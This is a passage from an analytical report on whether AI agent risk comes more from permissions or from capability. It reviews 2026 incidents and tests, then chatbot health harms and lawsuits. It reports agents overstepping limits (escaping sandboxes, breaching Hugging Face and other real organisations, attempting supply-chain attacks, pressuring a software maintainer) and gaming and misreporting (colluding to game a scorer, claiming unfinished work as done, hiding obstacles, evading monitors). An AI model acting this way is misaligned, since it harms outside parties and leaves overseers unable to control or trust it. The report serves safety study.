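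Removing a permission also removes some of the benefit. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings, but an assistant that ignores outside messages can't summarise a customer's complaint. A personal agent is useful largely because it has all four permissions. Its owner could still limit each of them, for instance by letting it pay only companies it has paid before and email only people in the address book. Such limits would greatly reduce what a hidden instruction could make the agent do.

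### Personal agents with real accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what personal agents do with wide permissions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual computer, on which it could run any command. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

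In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually offered to reset its email account, and did so after she confirmed. It lost access to its mail without properly checking that the secret was gone. Ash had asked for approval before a drastic step, as safety guidelines recommend, but the researcher had no authority to give it. A rule requiring approval therefore works only if the system can tell who has that authority.

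Shapira and colleagues counted at least ten significant security breaches. The agents obeyed strangers, revealed private information, ran destructive commands, and sometimes reported finishing work they hadn't done. They acted with fairly little autonomy, since people prompted most of their actions and they rarely used the features that let them start work on their own. Much of the danger came from what the agents could access when someone prompted them.

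The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so the study shows that such failures happen but not how often. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice by letting people other than the owner give instructions to an agent. A careful owner would probably have fewer problems, but OpenClaw claims more than three million users, and many of them won't be careful.

Agents have also caused trouble for ordinary users. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* relays a New York Times report that the founder of a technology company asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. In practice, permission to arrange the slot had let the agent commit him to a price. The head of Tasklet, the company that makes the agent, said such problems can arise from conflicting instructions. A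 spending limit in the software would have prevented this one even if the instructions were unclear.

An agent can also harm someone who never agreed to use one. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to book a morning class. The agent reportedly got into the booking system through a security flaw and removed another customer from the waiting list. This account relies on the user's own story, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled study. If the account is accurate, the agent had permission to use a website but did more than the website's owner allowed.

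### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the most serious incident of 2026 with a detailed public record, the agents started with much narrower permissions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent could run programs on a virtual computer and install software packages from a store that OpenAI ran internally. The agents weren't supposed to reach the open internet or communicate with each other. OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full capabilities.

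The agents reached the internet and then got into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the workers (programs that process data) behind its dataset service. They obtained passwords and keys for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

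The agents did less damage than this access might suggest. They copied some private data into public collections and changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never reached the company's product. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Both companies still had to investigate, replace credentials and rebuild systems, and an attacker intent on harm could have done much more with the same access.

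In a separate investigation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Permission to install packages was enough for the agents to set up a shared message board. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. Some of the detailed counts may therefore be wrong, though the general picture is secure.

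For the power-to-act view, this incident is evidence that a system's written permissions can differ greatly from what it can reach. The package store had an internet connection and was shared by many agents, so access to it brought them much closer to the internet and to each other than OpenAI intended. An engineer who reviewed only the list of permitted tools would have missed this.

Permissions don't explain why the agents attacked anyone. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes training runs in which models increasingly probed the limits of their environment and sometimes earned rewards for it. They also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks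 that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then continued.

The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer the scoring program checked for, but in their messages and reasoning they assumed that it would also check how they had found it, which it didn't. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring program. A model with the same permissions but less tendency to cheat might have stopped at the first impossible task.

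People also missed chances to stop it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. These missed chances fit the use-and-scale camp's view that the incident was an ordinary organisational failure.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

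An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government service for health statistics, the Medicare portal, during internal training. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* reports that the agent met an obstacle while doing research and used a flaw in the service to continue. Nobody had asked it to practise cyberattacks. The known harm was the unauthorised access itself, and OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it had notified the people affected.

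TechRadar also mentions 53 cases in which OpenAI's agents uploaded images from users to outside websites during research and testing. The links were unlisted, but the images had left OpenAI's control. An agent may upload a picture as a routine step in its task, such as viewing it in a different program, but the person in the picture might consider the upload a serious breach of privacy.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had permission to attack practice targets inside what was supposed to be a closed environment, run by an outside company. Tolomia (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests* that somebody had left the environment connected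 to the internet. This mistake in the permissions put real organisations within the models' reach.

State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed the breaches. Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its records. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, which works out to about one incident per 47,000 runs.

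That low rate probably combines runs under very different conditions. A run in a properly closed environment could not have reached a real company. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 of the runs had been connected to the internet, the rate among those would have been one in 333. Measuring a permission's risk requires counting only the runs that had it.

### Whether retrieval alone could have done it

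If the same models had only been able to answer questions from a fixed collection of documents, they could have told a researcher how to reset an email account or drafted a letter accepting the Davos fee, but a person would have had to reset the account or send the letter. They couldn't have entered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal or the three organisations in Anthropic's tests. All the 2026 incidents described here therefore needed permissions that such a product doesn't have.

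The answer is less certain for a search agent that can visit any web address. The Medicare incident is the closest case, because that agent was also looking for information. On some websites, just requesting an address changes something. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that used a channel for fetching web content to create a repository on Hugging Face, using other people's credentials that they had found online. This shows that "web access" may include much more than reading. It doesn't prove that a search product could do the same, because those agents could also run code, which most search products don't allow.

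A developer can make retrieval safer by enforcing the read-only limit outside the model. The software could accept only search queries and requests for ordinary public pages, refuse to submit forms or passwords, and keep private data away from any system that chooses which web addresses to visit. Telling the model to only read would be a much weaker safeguard, since OpenAI's agents ignored limits that they had recognised in their own reasoning.

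Most of this supports the power-to-act camp, but it shows only that permissions were necessary. The capability camp can argue that capability was necessary too, because a 2023 model with the same permissions would probably not have got into Hugging Face. When a harm needs two causes, removing either one prevents it, and we can't tell from a single incident which contributed more.

### Data that would separate permissions from capability

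We can't yet settle this from public incident databases. The OECD's database draws on news reports and uses AI to summarize and classify events. Its entry on Anthropic's tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), records the cause and the company's response, including a temporary halt in training. But journalists report the most dramatic failures, not the tasks that agents complete correctly. Without the number of uneventful tasks, we can't calculate a failure rate.

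According to The Decoder, METR has suggested that investigators record the details of a serious incident, including the models involved, the conditions, the active safeguards and the root cause in training. To measure the effect of permissions, companies would also need to record what each system was allowed to do, what it could actually reach, and who approved its actions. They would need the same information for a random sample of tasks in which nothing went wrong.

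Researchers could then compare four groups. The numbers here are invented and show serious incidents per million tasks.

| | Can only retrieve and answer | Can also act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 1 | 20 |
| Newer model | 2 | 40 |

In this case, adding permissions multiplies incidents by twenty, while upgrading the model only doubles them. Permissions would explain far more of the risk, and limiting them would be the better way to reduce it. If the older model's figure in the second column were 2 and the newer one's were 200, permissions would matter little for the older model but a great deal for the newer one. Developers would then have to tighten permissions as their models improved. The UK AI Security Institute compares models that have the same permissions, so its results can help fill in a column but can't show how the two columns differ.

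Company records could be misleading about how permissions affect harm, because owners may give wide permissions to their best models and use them for their hardest work. A difference in harm between agents with wide and narrow permissions could then come from the model, the permissions or the tasks. When a company introduces a new permission, such as sending email, it could avoid this problem by giving the permission to a random half of the users who want it. Both halves would use the same model, and any difference in harm would come from the permission.

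By the formula used for the biology trials, such a trial would need about 1.2 million tasks per group if serious incidents happened in 2 of every 100,000 tasks without the permission and 4 with it. Large AI companies handle that many tasks, but outside researchers would need their help to reach that number. A smaller trial could count attempts that a safeguard blocked, which are probably more common, although a blocked attempt doesn't show how much harm it would have done. Companies would also have to search their records for harm rather than wait for complaints, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered didn't know it had happened.

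## Whether more capable systems are more dangerous in practice

Testers can isolate the effect of capability by giving different models the same task and permissions. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have compared GPT-6 Astra with its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra stayed within its limits much more reliably than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but it attacked outsiders more often than Sol in AISI's simulations.

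### Where the stronger model behaved better

OpenAI tested its models on office work in realistic email, browsing and sales software. Every task had a safe solution, but ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made it easy for a careless model to leak data or spend money without approval. The table shows results from this and other tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
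| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a written policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tried to get round a restriction after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Obeyed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Followed hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

OpenAI designed most of these tests to provoke failures, so customers should see much lower failure rates. The comparison is still informative, and there is good reason to expect a stronger model to do better, since it is more likely to understand what the user wants, notice a suspicious message and find the safe way to finish the task. Stronger models also tended to do better in the tests of search assistants and in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests.

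The written policy prevented more than half of Sol's unwanted outcomes but made little difference to Astra. A company that can't afford the better model could therefore get much of its benefit by writing clear instructions.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's performance on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. On these tasks, which resemble ordinary work more closely, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But the flags came from a monitor that read each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Some of the drop in flags may therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

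### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

A better score on a safety test can mean only that a model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely results on each safety test followed it. Results on many safety tests followed it closely, so a company could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which is what the title means. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models rated as less safe because they knew more.

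A fairer measure of progress compares each model with others of similar ability:

extra safety = safety score − score expected at that level of capability

Suppose a company's old model scored 70 on a safety test and its new one scores 80. If models as capable as the new one average 78, the new model's score is ten points higher than the old one's but only two points higher than expected.

A customer may not care where the other eight points came from, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is useful either way. The source matters when somebody uses the score to argue that a stronger model is safe to release. The ability that raised the score by those eight points may also make the model better at causing harm, which the safety test doesn't measure.

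Astra's improvement on the office tasks doesn't look like a side effect of capability alone. OpenAI also tested Sol's two sister models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Sol scored highest of the three on a medical test for professionals, a rough guide to general ability, with 60.5 against 57.7 for Terra and 55.7 for Luna. But Terra caused the fewest unwanted outcomes on the office tasks, with 13.5%, against 18.8% for Sol and 19.7% for Luna.

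Three models are too few to establish a rule, but Astra's 3.4% is more likely due to OpenAI training it to be careful before consequential actions. If so, its good behaviour depends on how well that training carries over to situations unlike the ones it covered.

### Unauthorised attacks during AISI's July test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

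| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped, unlike the agents that reached Hugging Face.

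Mythos 5 did this much more often than Sol, and capability doesn't explain the difference. The two models differed much more in what they were inclined to do than in ability. Both nearly completed another of AISI's simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

The 21% is also an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they couldn't, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Mythos 5 still misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

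### The September simulations

AISI then ran a test in simulation. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave a pre-release version of Astra and two older models 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model had a hard cybersecurity task, earlier attempts had failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on. Other language models produced all the replies from the simulated outside world, so the test couldn't hurt anyone.

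The researchers counted how often a model attempted a complete supply-chain attack, which means putting harmful code into software that other people install. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets were outside the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra attempted one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did.

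These rates are for models without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which Souly and colleagues think would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Clearer instructions also helped a great deal. In ten scenarios where Astra had been especially likely to attack, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence ruling out any target not on the list, it attacked in 4 of 49. An 8% failure rate after an explicit prohibition is still far too high for a system that can break into computers.

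Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of the runs in those ten scenarios, which the older models never did. The same automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. A real person might have refused many of these requests. Astra could therefore be safer than the older models when supervised but more dangerous when left alone.

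### Why the two testers ranked the models differently

OpenAI's trap test had given the opposite ranking. Sol attacked the surrounding systems in more than half of the runs, and Astra did so in none. Both testers ran the models without safeguards and let them reason at length, so neither condition explains the reversal.

OpenAI's traps were in the equipment running the test, whereas the victims in AISI's test were people outside it who maintained public software. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, although it says it didn't train Astra on copies of this trap test. Astra may have learned not to tamper with a test without learning that strangers on the internet are off limits. If so, OpenAI's zero is real but covers a narrow range of behaviour. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't establish good behaviour elsewhere.

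A second possibility is that Astra recognised AISI's scenarios as simulations and attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. Souly and colleagues believe this may have driven some of the attacks. This explanation isn't very reassuring, because Mythos 5 had wrongly described its real victims in July as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined that mistake in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They resumed the July attack in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. As they added more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly when asked directly whether an attack would harm somebody, but with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it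 attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this study often continued the attack even though they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. One was GPT-5.5, which had never delivered malicious code in the September test. In that test it had to think of the attack itself, but in this study it was given a summary of an attack that was nearly ready. It may therefore have delivered no malicious code in September because it didn't think of the attack or couldn't carry it out, not because it would have refused. The summary may also have encouraged it to continue. A weak model can look well behaved because nobody has tested it with a good plan.

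The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, although Anthropic had found it roughly as capable as Mythos 5.1. This is the best evidence in the study that a developer can improve a model's behaviour without making it weaker. But Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement came from Opus 5.5 suspecting it was being tested. They left Astra out of the comparison because it was too good at noticing simulations. As models get better at recognising tests, good results will become weaker evidence of how they behave when nobody is testing them.

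### The Astra release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI had praised the older GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour three weeks earlier.

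OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some of them. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since better models will face harder situations and may be better at passing tests. He is probably right, because a model that oversteps as often as its predecessor but can do more damage each time is riskier.

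As capability rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, behaviour improved on some tests, worsened on others and later stopped improving on most. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger models automatically behave better, or automatically behave worse.

### How small improvements can cause a jump in danger

Even when ability rises smoothly, the chance of completing a long attack can rise suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each succeeds with probability p, the results are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. Then

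chance of completing the attack = p³²

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 98% makes the whole attack about fifteen times as likely to succeed, even though a test of single steps would show only a modest improvement. The same calculation applies to useful work, so a developer that improves an agent's reliability on long projects may also improve its ability to complete a long attack.

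AISI has a simulated network called The Last Ones that takes 32 steps to break into. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts soon afterwards.

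Under the simple model, a completion rate of 30% corresponds to 96.3% reliability at each step, and 60% corresponds to 98.4%. Improving reliability by about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. But each version made only ten attempts, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

The formula can also make a model look more willing to cause harm when it has only become more able. In an invented example, two models each start an unauthorised five-stage attack in 40% of runs. The model that gets through each stage 70% of the time completes an attack in 6.7% of runs, and the model that gets through each stage 94% of the time completes one in 29.4%. These results are close to AISI's September figures for Sol and Astra, although the two models in the example are equally willing to attack.

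That probably doesn't fully explain the real results, because Souly and colleagues found that Astra took a range of unauthorised actions more often, not only the last one. They also note that models sometimes got stuck at an early stage until their budget ran out, so ability must have had some effect on the rates. The harm to the victim of a completed attack is the same whether the cause was greater willingness or greater ability. But a developer needs to know which it was, because training can reduce a model's willingness to attack, while a model that is only more able needs stronger barriers around it.

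### When the steps aren't independent

The 32 steps vary in difficulty. If they were all equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, a model that averaged 16 steps would succeed at each step about 95.3% of the time and complete the whole attack about 22% of the time. Opus 4.6 apparently never completed it, since Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. This could be bad luck, because a model with a 22% chance would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, but Opus 4.6 more likely kept getting stuck at the same hard steps.

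In that case, one missing skill can matter more than average reliability. A model that can't do step 20 never completes the attack, however good it is at the other 31 steps, and a successor that has learned this skill may complete it nearly every time. The jump would then be sharper than the formula predicts and harder to foresee from the model's average score.

A failed step also needn't end the attempt. An agent that fails a step 10% of the time but can try it three times, with independent results, fails it only 0.1% of the time. Its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to about 97%. An agent's chance of success therefore depends on time and money as well as skill, and AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed more computation. In a defended network, however, the first failure might raise an alarm and make every later step harder. AISI's earlier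 simulated networks had no active defenders, so agents could retry with very little penalty.

A later AISI test, Zero Energy, showed a larger jump. It simulated a well-protected company network with no planted way in. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

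The conditions were easier than in most real attacks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the network's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the failed prediction shows that it is risky to count on seeing a dangerous ability well in advance.

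Other tests show more gradual progress. The security company Irregular gives models real software and hardware to attack, without planting any flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra beat Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but left most medium and hard challenges unsolved. Neither model solved any at the top level. A jump in performance on one network therefore doesn't mean every attack became possible at once.

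### Fewer accidents and a worse worst case

Whether a newer model is more dangerous also depends on whether we measure the average harm per task or the worst harm the model could do. One can fall while the other rises. The figures below are hypothetical and cover a million tasks.

| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mistakes, costing £100 each | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of ordinary mistakes | £500,000 | £100,000 |
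| Chance of one major incident | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of a major incident | £1 million | £100 million |
| Expected total cost | £510,000 | £1,100,000 |

The newer model makes a fifth as many ordinary mistakes, and nearly all its users would rightly call it safer. Its expected harm is still more than twice as high, because a rare major incident would be so much worse. If its developer cut the chance of such an incident below about 0.4%, the newer model would also be safer overall.

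OpenAI's office tests mainly measure ordinary mistakes, while AISI's simulations mainly test for major incidents. Good results on the office tests can't make up for not knowing how likely a major incident is. To show from experience alone that major incidents happen less than once in 100 million tasks, a company would need about 300 million tasks without one. Running those tasks would expose the public to the danger, so the company has to rely on simulations and on limiting what the model can access.

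The two kinds of harm can also fall on different people. A company that switches to the newer model gets fewer mistakes in its invoices, while a break-in could hurt people who have never used the product. The company may therefore conclude from its own experience that it is safe to widen the model's permissions, which is one of the ways Redwood Research expects capability to raise risk.

### Tests that would show the shape of the curve

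AISI's July and September results compare only a few models, and the conditions changed between tests. To learn how danger changes with capability, researchers would need to run the same tests on every new generation and retest older models alongside it. Every model should have the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The tests should include several models from each generation, because sister models such as Luna, Terra and Sol help separate the effect of ability from the effect of a new training method.

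For each model, researchers should record how often it starts an unauthorised action, how often it finishes one it has started, and how much damage the finished action would do. They could measure how often models finish by giving each one the same half-finished attack, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. They could also score single steps as well as whole attacks. If success at single steps rose smoothly while completed attacks jumped, the many-steps calculation would explain the jump. If one step suddenly went from impossible to easy, the jump would come from a new skill.

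Developers shouldn't see the scenarios beforehand, since they could train a model to behave well only in those. Testers also need to estimate how often each model identifies a scenario as a possible simulation, and to compare its behaviour with records of real use. They should repeat the tests with the safeguards on, because that is the version customers use.

By the formula used for the biology trials, about 40 independent runs per model would be enough to distinguish an attack rate of 6% from one of 29%, but distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300. Tests will therefore need more runs as models improve and failures become rarer. Running one scenario many times is also no substitute for testing many different scenarios.

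If stronger models started far fewer unauthorised actions in scenarios new to them, and the drop outweighed the extra damage they could do, greater capability would be making AI safer in practice. If they started about as many but finished more of them, each generation would be more dangerous than the last, even though the usual alignment scores stayed the same.

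## How much concern everyday AI products deserve

OpenAI and AISI tested what advanced models do when something tempts them to break into a computer. Most people use AI for more ordinary things, through search summaries, chatbots, shopping assistants and personal agents. Arguments about how dangerous these products are often mix up three questions:

- Can the product cause a catastrophe?
- Can it hurt the people who use it?
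- Does the model inside it pose a larger risk somewhere else?

A person can reasonably think that the chatbot on their phone is fairly safe to use and also that its developer needs strict supervision. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine can kill the person who asked, but that conversation can't cause a catastrophe. A copy of the same model with its filters off might help somebody attack a hospital's computers, and shutting down the chatbot wouldn't prevent that.

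### Wrong health advice in search summaries

Google shows AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary search results, so people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) reported that some of these summaries contained false health information. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. Doctors normally recommend the reverse, and specialists thought that following the summary could increase patients' risk of death, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026).

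Google disputed the findings, saying that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the summaries link to reputable sources and are broadly accurate (Search Engine Journal, *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*). About a week later, The Guardian (2026) reported that Google had removed some of the health summaries. According to Sify, two of the affected searches asked for the normal range of liver blood tests and liver function tests. A wrong answer to either could lead someone with serious liver disease to think they were healthy.

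Google and its critics could both be right, because a product can be accurate on nearly every health question and still give thousands of people dangerous advice. The investigation shows that such errors happen, but it can't show how often, because the examples weren't a random sample of searches. It found people at risk but didn't measure how many followed the advice. Google's point about links is weaker, since a summary can link to a good page and still misstate what is on it.

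Removing the summary from particular searches also helps only people who word their question in those ways. A warning could help more people, and Google says its summaries tell people when to seek expert advice. But Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google didn't show such warnings when it first presented medical advice. Many readers stop at the first few lines and would not see them.

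### People in distress who talk to chatbots

People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
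| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If the shares had stayed the same, about 1.8 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning, and about 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania.

These figures measure how many people in trouble use ChatGPT. They don't show that it caused the trouble or made it worse, since any service with a billion users will have many who are ill or desperate. Someone the chatbot persuaded to phone a friend would count towards the 0.15%, and so would someone it encouraged to self-harm.

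The figures are also uncertain measures of exposure. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that its software catches more of the real cases, and as with the sepsis alerts, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 0.05% of users are planning suicide and the software detects all of them, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. It would flag about 0.15% of all users, and two thirds of those flagged would not be planning suicide. The true figure could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because some people hide their distress.

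OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of ChatGPT's answers that met its standards from 77% to 91% on a set of conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI picked conversations that models tend to handle badly, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so experts often disagree about what a good answer is.

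### What the lawsuits have established

Some families argue that chatbots did cause harm, and a San Francisco court is handling many of the claims against OpenAI together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first group, which began with the lawyers' request to combine eight cases, five of them about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In August the judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

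The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it.

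Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and encourage somebody's despair in another. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that the chatbot caused his death, but it may still have made a difference. A company whose product reaches a billion people also has to expect that some of them will be vulnerable.

Other cases involve medical advice. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) describes a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19 after combining drugs and alcohol. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use but began to do so after OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that he had used a version that is no longer available. If the parents are right, the newer model was more dangerous for him than the older one. Another family alleges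 that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medicine that was keeping their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

Chatbot users may also harm others. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue alongside a separate one from his mother's estate. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

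Much of the legal argument is about whether a chatbot is a product or a service. A maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, and for a service the families would generally have to prove carelessness. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court treated the chatbot as a product in an earlier case against Character.ai, a company whose users talk to invented characters, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so neither reading gives the families a firm precedent.

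Character.ai and Google agreed to settle several families' suits in 2026. A settlement compensates a family but doesn't establish what caused a death. Character.ai still had more than 20 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Florida had in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming its products were safe, especially for children. The states can pursue that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so their cases may reveal more about what the company knew than about how much harm it did.

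### Why nobody knows the rate of harm

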